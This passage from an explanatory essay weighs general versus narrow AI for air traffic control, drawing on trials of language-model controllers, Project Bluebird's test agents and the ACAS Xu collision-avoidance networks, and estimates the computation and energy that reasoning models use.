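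Branwen also argues that freedom to choose makes a system more intelligent. A program that can choose which parts of its input to examine, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from and what experiments to run can concentrate on the cases it finds hardest. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in the human games. Records of expert work lack the most disastrous mistakes because experts avoid them, so a tool that has learned only from such records may be dangerously incompetent as soon as the work stops being routine. Air traffic controllers' records, for example, would contain very few near-collisions.

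He adds a short proof that an agent can match any tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do, because an agent can always choose to only give answers, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time left to benefit from exploring. A program can't explore by giving bad instructions to real aircraft, so in tactical control it would have to learn this in a simulator.

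The proof is about the best an agent can do, but a safety regulator cares at least as much about the worst, and a tool that can't instruct an aircraft can't do it by mistake. An agent can also be free to choose its computations without being free to act. Agent Mallard, for example, could choose which remedies to simulate even if nobody connected it to a radio. AlphaGo shows that neither freedom requires generality, so a narrow agent would satisfy much of Branwen's argument.

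Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. That pressure is strongest in businesses such as high-speed trading, where a firm that waits for human approval loses to a faster one. But air traffic control centres don't compete to handle the same aircraft, and an organisation that may have to answer in court for a collision has good reason to prefer a slower system whose decisions it can explain.

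Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, note that air traffic organisations may refuse even a system that statistically outperforms people, because nobody can be sure it won't fail in unpredictable ways. Performance alone will therefore not persuade them to adopt a general model. But growing traffic could make the present arrangements harder to sustain, which would give these organisations a reason to reconsider.

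### A job that keeps changing

Bieger and Thórisson nevertheless think that the job calls for something close to general intelligence. They analysed arrival control, the task of keeping a steady flow of aircraft into an airport while maintaining separation. It looks like a task for a narrow system, but rules and directives can change from day to day, and controllers have to cope with whatever else happens. The researchers wanted a system that could learn the work gradually beside a human controller, instead of one that programmers had to alter for every new directive. They put its requirements into four groups:

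- **Ways of learning.** The system should learn from worked examples, from data without labels, from rewards, and from teaching, which includes demonstrations and explanations.
- **Cumulative learning.** It should learn several tasks, continuously and sometimes from very few examples, and use old knowledge to learn new things without forgetting what it knew.
- **Flexibility.** It should cope with surprises, a changing number of aircraft and the pressure of time. It should adapt when people tell it that a rule has changed, take on new tasks without reprogramming, and call a person when it is unsure. Users should be able to switch off individual tasks.
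- **Understandability.** People should be able to read what it has learned and trace its decisions, and its parts should be small enough to verify.

The two researchers then judged the main kinds of AI against this list by examining their designs, without running them. They concluded that neural networks failed almost every requirement. Only two experimental systems designed for general intelligence did well, and Thórisson had helped to develop one of them, AERA. That verdict is now out of date. A language model can accept a new rule in plain words, work from a handful of examples and take a list of any number of aircraft. It still doesn't normally learn from experience while in use, and its decisions are still hard to trace.

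The requirements hold up better today than the verdict, but not all of them are reasons to use a general model. A conventional program can handle a varying number of aircraft, and if the minimum separation changes from 5 miles to 3, somebody can change one number. It is also easier to build a narrow system from small, readable parts that people can verify and switch off. The strongest case for generality rests on the need to handle kinds of directives that no programmer anticipated, and on Bieger and Thórisson's ambition for one system to keep taking over more of a controller's tasks. A centre that only wanted to automate arrivals, and kept people on hand for surprises, could drop many of the requirements.

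General models have since been tested in a role like an air traffic controller's. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) transcribed the radio exchanges from a light aircraft's tour of San Francisco Bay and asked nine language models to play the controller over 36 turns. Another model, GPT-5.5, scored the replies out of 5. They averaged about 4.1 for handling callsigns but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. A human expert who rescored a sample gave higher marks, but also rated correctness lowest. The models were much better at sounding like controllers than at controlling traffic, and pilots find it harder to catch a mistake when it is confident and fluent.

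Narrowing the models with instructions also worked badly. The lightest instructions produced the replies most like the real controller's, while the longest and strictest set reduced the main similarity score by 35%. Under the strict rules, models began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance, and each such answer became part of the conversation and made another more likely. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, most of the drop in the score disappeared. Writing more rules may therefore not be enough to turn a general model into a dependable narrow one.

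The models in the trial were at a disadvantage because they had no live data on traffic, weather or airspace. Ghazanfari and colleagues think this data would help more than better instructions, but for now they advise keeping language models out of direct control and using them to draft routine messages or to train controllers. Extra training for the models is another option. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes a language model that researchers trained further to keep small drones apart, and that model runs at close to the speed the task requires.

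## How much computation and energy creative reasoning takes

A language model that is fast enough to keep small drones apart may still use far more computation than the job needs. How much more depends on whether you count the computation used to train the model to reason creatively, to keep that ability available while the model does other work, or to do the creative reasoning itself. People who say creative machines use a lot of computation often don't specify which of these they mean.

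### Training, carrying and using an ability

A model is trained once for all its users, and outsiders know little about how much energy that takes. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* explains that researchers can partly estimate the energy a model uses to answer by running open models on their own machines, but can't really estimate the energy that went into training.

A model made large enough for creative reasoning uses more computation per token than a small one, even for a one-word answer, because the computer combines each token with the active parameters whether or not the question needs them. AI Energy Score, a project led by researchers at the software company Salesforce and at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, has measured the electricity processors use for simple jobs such as sorting texts into categories. The smallest model in the older T5 family used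 2.22 watt-hours (Wh) to sort 1,000 texts, the version with 3 billion parameters used 11.68 Wh, and the version with 11 billion used 27.79 Wh. A small model specialised in film reviews used 0.22 Wh. These amounts are all small, since a watt-hour runs a 10-watt LED bulb for six minutes, but the largest is more than 100 times the smallest.

Designers can reduce the computation a large model does for each token by using a "mixture of experts". They divide many of the model's parameters into groups, called experts, and a small part of the network selects a few groups for each token, leaving the rest unused. Hugging Face lists this among the reasons why OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use relatively little energy. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The computer still has to store all 671 billion, and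 engineers can't save memory by removing a "creative" expert, because experts don't generally correspond to skills that a person could name.

A model that can reason creatively uses extra computation and energy only when it writes more tokens or makes more attempts. For example, Dauner and Socher (2025) tested 14 open models on exam questions in *Energy costs of communicating with AI*. On some history questions, Cogito wrote no intermediate steps even though its reasoning mode was on.

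Other models in the same test used more tokens. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1 generated 14,187 tokens on a single mathematics question, although the prompt called for only the number of the right option. An operator who wants to avoid using computation on unneeded reasoning should therefore switch reasoning off or cap its length, instead of relying on the model to keep its answers short.

### Estimating the computation

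The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. To process a token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. This gives a simple estimate:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens × attempts

For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a short answer of 200 tokens takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 200 = 4 × 10¹³ FLOPs. The table compares this with the computation needed for longer reasoning and for repeated attempts.

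| Use | Tokens per attempt | Attempts | FLOPs | Multiple of the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 200 | 1 | 4 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Long reasoning | 10,000 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Long reasoning, repeated | 10,000 | 100 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5,000 |

The formula has no term for creativity. Creative work takes more computation and energy only because it tends to need more tokens and more attempts, most of which fail.

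Replacing a large model with a small one may save no computation if the small one reasons at length to make up for its size. The small programming specialist that Ficek and colleagues trained has 3 billion active parameters, so it needs 6 × 10¹³ FLOPs to write 10,000 tokens. That is 1.5 times what the 100-billion-parameter model needs for its short answer.

For training, a common rule of thumb replaces the 2 with a 6, because the software also works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, as much as producing 150 billion short answers. A service that gave a billion short answers a day would use that much computation in five months. If it gave only 10,000-token answers at the same rate, it would do so in three days.

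The formula is rough because it leaves out the work of relating each new token to the earlier ones, which grows as the text gets longer. Reading tokens takes computation too, which adds little for a short question but a lot for an agent that reads scientific papers.

### From arithmetic to electricity

Energy use isn't exactly proportional to the number of FLOPs, mainly because moving data also takes energy. The processor has to fetch the active parameters from memory before it can compute the next token, and this may take longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore process many customers' requests in a batch, so that one fetch can be used for all of them. A model that handles one request at a time on a laboratory machine can use many times more energy per answer than the same model in a busy data centre, for the same number of FLOPs.

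Long answers make batching harder because the software keeps a working record of the text so far, which takes up memory and limits how many answers the machine can handle at once. Cooling, networks and idle spare machines also use electricity. Mytton notes in *Energy use of AI inference* that the AI processors accounted for only 58% of the energy in Google's figures for its Gemini service.

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, avoid counting FLOPs and start from how fast a server produces tokens. In slightly simplified form, their formula is

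E = PUE × P × L / (3.6 × S)

where E is the energy for one query in watt-hours, P is the server's power in kilowatts, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and S is the number of tokens per second that the server produces for all its users together. PUE is the data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers, and the 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. Suppose a server draws 7.1 kilowatts and produces 2,300 tokens a second in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2. An answer of 300 tokens then takes 1.2 × 7.1 × 300 / (3.6 × 2,300), or about 0.31 Wh.

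Estimates based on active parameters can differ greatly from estimates of energy use. By active parameter count, DeepSeek-R1 should need about an eleventh of the computation of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Yet Oviedo and colleagues estimate that an ordinary query takes 0.63 Wh on R1 and 0.39 Wh on the Llama model. R1 needs ten processors to hold its parameters, while the Llama model needs eight, and a batch of unrelated requests probably uses so many different experts that the computer has to fetch most of them anyway. In the same analysis, a smaller mixture of experts, Mixtral 8x22B, used 0.06 Wh, less than the 0.09 Wh used by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and no experts.

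### Measurements with reasoning on and off

*The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) describes a test of 40 open models that AI Energy Score published in December 2025. The researchers ran all the models on the same hardware with the same 1,000 prompts, which ranged from who won the Super Bowl in a particular year to harder math problems, and tracked electricity use with a program called CodeCarbon. On average, models with reasoning on used about 30 times more energy than models that lacked it or had it switched off. The first version of the story, published on Bloomberg Government on December 4, put the figure at 100 times, and The Star reprinted that number the next day, but it was later corrected to 30.

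The effect of reasoning on energy use varied widely between models. A slimmed-down version of DeepSeek-R1 used 50 Wh for the 1,000 prompts with reasoning off and 7,626 Wh with it on, about 150 times as much. One of Microsoft's Phi-4 models went from 18 Wh to 9,462 Wh, more than 500 times as much. OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model used 5,313 Wh on its low reasoning setting and 8,504 Wh on its high one, 60% more. Among the reasoning models, the length of the output affected energy use more than the size of the model did. AI Energy Score lists SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, at 12,791 Wh with reasoning on, about 35% more than the much larger Phi-4 model.

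These ratios depend as much on the short answers as on the long ones. With reasoning off, the Phi-4 model used 18 Wh for 1,000 prompts, or 0.018 Wh per prompt, so it probably wrote only a few words each time. Almost any full explanation would use much more energy than that.

Dauner and Socher asked each model 500 questions on philosophy, world history, international law, algebra and school mathematics twice, once with four answer options and once with none. They measured the electricity used on a single NVIDIA A100 processor and converted it to emissions at the global average of 480 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

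On multiple-choice questions, the larger Cogito model caused 8.20 grams of emissions with reasoning off and 411.72 grams with it on, 50 times as much. But its answers were limited to a single word with reasoning off and had no limit with reasoning on. With no limit in either mode, the smaller Cogito model caused 56.30 grams with reasoning off and 371.87 grams with it on, between six and seven times as much. Much of the fiftyfold difference therefore came from the one-word limit.

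*Reasoning Boosts Carbon Emissions*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the work, reports that the 14 models produced an average of 109.52 grams of emissions on the 500 questions with options and 345.55 grams without. That corresponds to about 0.46 Wh per question with options and 1.4 Wh without. According to the summary, the emissions figures are probably too high for commercial services, because newer processors are more efficient and many data centres buy cleaner electricity.

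Both accounts contrast multiple-choice questions with free or open-ended answers, but the questions were the same in both formats. Each had one known right answer, so the models didn't have to invent anything. The open-ended format took more resources because the models wrote more. Their final answers grew from 38 tokens on average to 435, and the reasoning models' intermediate steps grew from 544 tokens to 859. The difference is therefore not evidence that open-ended thinking takes three times the resources of routine thinking. Restricting a general model to short, fixed phrases gets much of the same saving without making the model narrower.

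### Long queries in a large service

AI Energy Score ran its models without batching. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that measurements and estimates of this kind overstate the energy use of a large commercial service by 4 to 20 times. For a more realistic estimate, they simulated 10,000 queries using published speeds for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, running on NVIDIA H100 servers. They varied the length of the answer, the server's power and the data centre's overhead.

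Long reasoning took about 13 times as much energy as ordinary queries. Ordinary queries, with a median answer of 300 tokens, used a median of 0.31 Wh, and half fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Long reasoning, with a median of 5,000 tokens, used a median of 3.91 Wh, and half fell between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. An earlier draft, *Energy Use of AI Inference: Efficiency Pathways and Test-Time Compute*, gave medians of 0.34 and 4.32 Wh, nearly the same ratio. The abstract of the final version, published in *Joule*, keeps the 0.31 Wh figure and describes the increase for long queries as more than tenfold.

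All the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI services and has an interest in low figures. Their estimate for ordinary queries does agree with others. OpenAI's chief executive has given 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, and Google has given 0.24 Wh for a typical Gemini prompt. Those companies have the same interest, but the ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 0.21 Wh on Llama 3.1 405B, less than the 0.39 Wh that the Microsoft team estimated for it. The team's figure for long reasoning is less reliable, because the simulation assumes that servers don't slow down any further once an answer passes 4,000 tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this probably underestimates the energy used by very long answers.

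A few long queries can dominate the total. If 10% of queries are long, the average is roughly

0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 3.91 = 0.67 Wh,

a little more than twice the 0.31 Wh of an ordinary query, and the long tenth accounts for well over half of it. Using medians like this is only a shortcut. In the full simulation, which includes the occasional enormous answer and some idle machines, a billion ordinary queries a day take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, and making 10% of them long raises that to 1.7. For comparison, a 30-megawatt data centre running at 80% of capacity uses just under 0.6 gigawatt-hours a day.

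More generally, if a share s of cases needs r times the usual energy, average energy use rises by a factor of 1 + s(r − 1). Suppose that in a routine job with rare surprises, one case in 10,000 needs the hundred long attempts in the table above, at 5,000 times the usual computation. The average then rises by only 50%. If the software made the same hundred attempts on one case in ten, the average would be about 500 times the usual level. A system that reasons creatively only when it has to can therefore use almost as little energy as one that never does, provided something reliably distinguishes the two kinds of case.

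### What research results have cost

Recent work in physics and mathematics gives a better idea of how much computation and energy it takes to find something new than exam questions and chatbot queries, which show little about it. However, most of the figures are prices, which also cover hardware, staff and profit.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run its own programs, solved 49 of them. All 50 attempts together cost $116.28, or $2.33 per problem. The model wrote about 18,400 tokens per problem. At the rate that Oviedo and colleagues found for long reasoning, this would take around 14 Wh, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much energy the model uses.

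Most of the cost of running GPT-6 Astra came from the tokens it read. Its public price is about $50 per million tokens written, so the 0.92 million tokens it wrote for all 50 problems cost about $46. The other $70 or so paid for more than 36 million tokens of reading, including scientific papers and the output of its own programs. Most of this was text that the provider had already processed once and could reuse cheaply. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model in the same test, wrote 25 times as many tokens and cost a third as much, but it solved only 27 problems.

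The problems required only moderate creativity. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend an existing result, and say they don't require great originality. The answers weren't limited to a fixed set, but an expert would have had a good idea of which method to use.

Larger pieces of research cost more, and their costs vary more. On the tasks in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which cover physics research from beginning to end, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost $26.91 on average and took 1.7 hours. Some tasks ran far longer than others, which raised the average well above the median of $15.24, and the most expensive 5% cost more than $90 each. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheaper models tested, cost an average of 68 cents per task at its highest setting.

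OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is at the far end of the range. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations could produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Around 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (2026). Even the general form of the answer was unknown beforehand. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set some groups of agents to prove that infinite speeds never arise and others to prove that they can, encouraged them to try different approaches, and periodically shared the most useful ideas between groups.

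The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, about seven million times as many as GPT-6 Astra used for a typical physics problem. Another model then took 17 hours to check the proof. If the agents used as much energy per token as the long queries in Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, writing those tokens took roughly 100 megawatt-hours, about what the 30-megawatt data centre uses in four hours. This is only a rough guess, because OpenAI used an unreleased model of unknown size and the estimate leaves out the energy used to process what the agents read.

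The cost in money is also uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put it in the "millions of dollars". Live Science reports that they said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. The programmer Simon Willison points out that $15 million is the public price of 300 billion tokens from GPT-6 Astra, the same number of tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on all the problems they attempted. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million, nearly three million times the price of one of the physics calculations.

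Some of the remaining 170 billion tokens went to solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which took nearly 100 agents around 50 hours. That result persuaded OpenAI to move agents to Navier–Stokes from the other famous problems it was trying. The work on those other problems was part of the computation needed to find out which one the agents could solve. Nobody could have known beforehand how much computation the result would take, and the same is true on a smaller scale whenever a system searches without knowing the method. An operator can set a budget for such a search, but can't be sure of getting an answer within it.

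Most inventions needed for everyday work are far smaller than a famous theorem. The controller with the silent aircraft and the closed airport, for example, needs one workable plan. One long attempt of 10,000 tokens would use about 8 Wh at the same rate, less than a 10-watt bulb uses in an hour.

### Efficiency gains and the ratio

All these amounts should fall. Oviedo and colleagues expect improvements that are already in use or close to it to cut the energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. They estimate that better models, including smaller ones trained to reproduce the outputs of larger ones, could improve efficiency by a factor of 1.5 to 10, better management of requests by 1.5 to 5, and better hardware and cooling by 1.5 to 2.5. Multiplying the largest gains would exaggerate the total because the gains overlap, so the researchers combine more moderate values. Their cautious example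 multiplies 1.5, 2 and 2.5 to get about 8, and their optimistic one multiplies 2, 2.5 and 4 to get 20.

Most of these gains apply about equally to short and long answers, so they reduce the energy both use but leave the ratio between them almost unchanged. In the simulation, a conservative set of improvements reduces the daily energy use of a billion ordinary queries from 0.73 gigawatt-hours to 0.33, and that of the mixture with 10% long queries from 1.7 to 0.8. The mixture uses 2.3 times as much energy as the ordinary queries before the improvements and 2.4 times as much after them. Long reasoning would use little enough energy to be practical for many more tasks, but companies would face much the same trade-off between short and long answers as they do today.

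Developers can narrow the ratio only by shortening the reasoning or by cutting the computation for long texts more than for short ones. Some methods let a model adjust the length of its reasoning to the problem, and have reduced the number of tokens by up to 40% with little loss of accuracy, which would bring the 13-fold difference down to about 8-fold. Another method, DeepConf, filters out weak lines of reasoning and has shortened queries about fivefold. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model that uses less computation to relate new tokens to earlier ones, needs a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's computation to write 100,000 tokens.

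Oviedo and colleagues warn that cheaper tokens can encourage longer answers and more elaborate agents, which could raise total energy use. Mytton expects the share of long queries to grow well beyond 10% as reasoning becomes the default setting. Mytton also argues that energy per completed task is now a better measure than energy per prompt, because an agent may call a model many times to fulfil a single request.

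## What air traffic control software has to compute

Energy per completed task is easier to estimate for air traffic control than for most work, because much of the job is geometry. The software has to predict where each aircraft will be, find pairs that will come too close, and change the plan for at least one aircraft in each pair. Agent Mallard, the prototype controller, does this by searching combinations of standard remedies.

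### How Agent Mallard finds a plan

Mallard needs airspace that people have already simplified. In open airspace, headings usually come in steps of 5 degrees, or 72 directions, and there are about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. That makes 1,440 combinations for one aircraft and about two million for a pair. Kent and colleagues designed Mallard for "systemised" airspace, where aircraft follow fixed routes by satellite navigation, with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to each side of a route's centreline. With three lanes instead of 72 headings, and the same 20 levels, a pair of aircraft has 3,600 combinations.

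The lanes also provide some of the separation. The two outer lanes are 7 miles apart and the navigation standard keeps each aircraft within a mile of its lane, so aircraft in opposite outer lanes stay at least 5 miles apart. If a crew loses radio contact, the aircraft continues along its lane, whereas an aircraft that a controller had put on an open-ended heading might fly out of the sector or into another aircraft's path.

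The program first gives each aircraft the plan it would follow if there were no other aircraft: climb to its preferred level, stay on the route, and descend as late as possible to the level agreed with the next sector. It then simulates all these plans together, including those of aircraft due to arrive within 15 minutes. Most instructions in a plan depend on conditions instead of clock times. For example, an aircraft rejoins its route once it is more than 5 miles to the side of the aircraft it is avoiding, so if the wind slows it, the instruction comes later.

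When the simulation shows several conflicts, Mallard starts with the earliest, because resolving that one may remove some of the others. It classifies the conflict in three ways:

- **Vertical movement:** both aircraft are level, one is level while the other climbs, one is level while the other descends, or one climbs while the other descends.
- **Direction:** the aircraft are head-on, crossing or parallel.
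- **Speed:** their speeds are similar, the first is faster, or the second is faster.

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 classes, each with its own ranked list of remedies. If one aircraft is overtaking another, Mallard first tries controlling their speeds or moving one to another lane for a while. For a head-on conflict, it tries different levels or lanes. Other remedies include having two aircraft swap levels while in separate lanes and having one trail the other at the same speed.

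Mallard changes only the part of each plan that caused the conflict. If the next simulation still shows a conflict, it adds a second remedy, and if necessary a third. It can't reverse a move until the reason for it has passed, so an aircraft that has moved right to avoid another may go further right but not back left. This stops the program from switching endlessly between two bad solutions. If three remedies don't produce a safe plan, Mallard withdraws the last remedy and tries the next on the list, going back further when a list runs out. It accepts the first complete plan that works, even if a later one would have been shorter.

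If the whole search fails, Mallard sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure in their tests. A failed search doesn't prove that the conflict had no solution, because the solution might have needed four remedies, or a remedy that isn't in the library.

Mallard resolved conflicts without creating new ones in a few simplified scenarios, but Kent and colleagues had not yet tested it systematically or measured its computing time. The design also assumes that there is no severe weather or equipment failure, and that a method built around pairs of aircraft can handle clusters of them.

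### Testing programs as trainee controllers

Mallard's simulator comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, the aim is to develop AI agents that could help and potentially advise controllers. The project tests the agents with a version of the assessment that NATS uses for its trainees.

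*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test AI programs with exercises from the basic course for trainee controllers. The course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, which the researchers rebuilt in their own simulator. Developers can use the practice exercises freely, but the final ones stay hidden, as they do for human trainees. Each program controls traffic in three half-hour exercises while an instructor watches and writes a report. A separate assessor reads the reports and gives an overall grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory for safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors.

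Instructors don't always agree, so the team asked at least seven of them to grade each of 19 recorded exercises, some controlled by trainees and some by programs. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. This is moderate agreement, and the instructors agreed about as much on the programs as on the trainees.

Two programs took the assessment in January 2025. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels, then repeatedly varies them and keeps the better versions. The assessor rated Falcon satisfactory only in coordination and did not rate Hawk satisfactory in any area. However, instructors gave Hawk higher marks for controlling technique in the individual exercises, because its solutions looked more like the ones they teach. Falcon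 tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones.

The developers then revised Hawk to detect conflicts earlier, move aircraft into position sooner and prioritize reaching the agreed exit levels. In August 2025, the assessor found it satisfactory in everything except safety. The improvement was large, though three exercises are a small sample and the developers had the assessor's earlier comments to work from.

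Falcon and Hawk both kept aircraft apart, but the comments on Hawk recorded one unsafe clearance and "six examples of failures to ensure separation". Trainees learn to issue instructions that will keep aircraft apart without further instructions. A controller might tell an aircraft to climb through another's level because a prediction shows that it will pass well clear, but if it climbs more slowly than expected, somebody has to step in. Stopping the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft would be safe whether or not the prediction was right.

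Mallard also simulates what would happen if every aircraft lost radio contact, which is intended to meet this standard. It hadn't yet been assessed, so nobody knows whether it would pass. The standard also requires more computation, because the software has to test each plan under many possible winds, delays and losses of radio contact, not just the most likely ones.

Project Bluebird's researchers also want to try their agents on live traffic. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a "shadow trial" in one sector, and the magazine Aerospace America reported that an experiment planned for 2026 would feed an agent real-time traffic information. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that the simulator is accurate enough for its intended uses.

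### Counting the operations

A rough calculation shows how little arithmetic the geometry needs. The workload here is illustrative, not a measurement of Mallard. Suppose a sector has 40 aircraft, which is a lot. They make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. The program looks an hour ahead in five-second steps, which makes 720 steps, and does so for 100 scenarios with different winds and delays. Checking the distance between two aircraft takes about 20 operations. One plan for the whole sector then takes

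780 × 720 × 100 × 20 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ FLOPs.

Now suppose that every conflict has six possible remedies and the program has to try all of them, to a depth of three. Counting the original plan, it runs

1 + 6 + 6² + 6³ = 259 simulations,

which takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. Most searches would be far shorter. If the first remedy works for each of two conflicts, the program needs only three simulations.

A language model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. That is about 700 times as many as the full search takes, and about 180,000 times as many as checking a single plan takes. The model would still need to run another program to do the 56 million distance checks that show whether the plan is safe.

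However, the estimate for the search leaves out predicting where each aircraft will be, which can take much more computation than comparing the positions afterwards. Pepper and colleagues report that their simulator runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so it needs 72 seconds to simulate an hour. At that speed, running 259 simulations one after another, each with only one scenario, would take more than five hours. If the simulator ran on a processor core drawing 10 watts, each simulated hour would use 0.2 Wh and the full search about 52 Wh, which is 13 times the 3.9 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues estimated for a long reasoning query.

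Simulating only the aircraft that a remedy affects, or checking roughly before checking in detail, could avoid much of this work. Kent and colleagues also suggest testing several remedies at once on different processor cores, which would save time but not much energy. A program written for speed could therefore achieve the huge advantage in the first calculation, but a system doesn't gain that advantage just by being narrow.

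### A huge table in a tiny network

Cockpit collision avoidance shows how small a narrow system can be when engineers do most of the computation beforehand. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, has five possible outputs for sideways manoeuvres: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one by 3.

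In the original design, the aircraft looks up each advisory in a table. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Engineers divide the possible values of each quantity into steps. Before any aircraft carries the system, a computer works out a score for every advisory in every resulting situation, accounting for how the encounter might develop and including a penalty for needless alerts.

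Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the table was too large for older aircraft computers, which could hold perhaps 120 megabytes. The full version took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers removed most of the entries in areas where the scores changed smoothly, it had 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

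The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the scores in the table. This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger model or of a calculation that takes a lot of computing. Their first network occupied 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long to run as looking up the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the loss of vertical separation. The aircraft needs only one of these in any given situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

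Ordinary training made the scores accurate on average but often changed which advisory scored highest. Julian and colleagues therefore penalized the network more heavily for scoring the best advisory too low or another too high. The share of turning advisories that matched the table rose from 72–74% to 90–94% in the large network.

The 45 networks that other researchers generally use are slightly bigger than those in the 2018 design. According to Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs. The number of weights, which multiply the signals between units, is

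5 × 50 + 5 × 50 × 50 + 50 × 5 = 13,000.

Another 305 parameters shift the units' values up or down. At four bytes per parameter, a network takes up 53 kilobytes, about as much as a small photograph. Running it once takes about 26,000 FLOPs, and a language model's 1,000-token answer takes nearly eight billion times as many. A real aircraft may need hundreds of runs for each piece of advice, because its sensors are imperfect and there may be up to 30 other aircraft nearby. A thousand runs would take about 26 million FLOPs.

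Compression changes some of the table's advice, though. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the full table. The networks agreed with it 92% to 99% of the time when it gave "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time when it called for a turn. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final version of Julian and colleagues' own networks had slightly fewer near-collisions than the table, 1.45 per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.47, although it reversed the direction of its advice more often. Both findings could hold for the same system, since a weak left turn may avoid a collision as well as a strong one. But a regulator who has approved the table would want to know about every difference.

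Boniol and colleagues avoided the differences by turning the table into a network of yes-or-no questions that stores each repeated sequence of questions only once. The network gives the same advice as the table in every listed situation, and each of its five parts takes up less than 3 megabytes instead of 944. But it doesn't keep the scores, so it can't yet combine advice about several aircraft.

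ACAS Xu has also become a standard subject for mathematical proofs about neural networks. It can be this small because its designers could list every relevant quantity and every possible answer. Its seven input numbers and five advisories can't represent situations such as a closed airport or a silent aircraft.

### Electricity compared with jet fuel

A general model would clearly use far more computation than the collision-avoidance networks, but this matters only if the total is large by aviation's standards. To find out, suppose a language model reasoned at length 50 times for every flight in the United States. That is a generous allowance, because good controllers try to issue as few instructions as possible, as Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*. The FAA's *Air Traffic By the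 Numbers* gives an average of 44,360 flights a day. At 3.9 Wh per decision, the total is

44,360 × 50 × 3.9 Wh ≈ 8.7 megawatt-hours a day.

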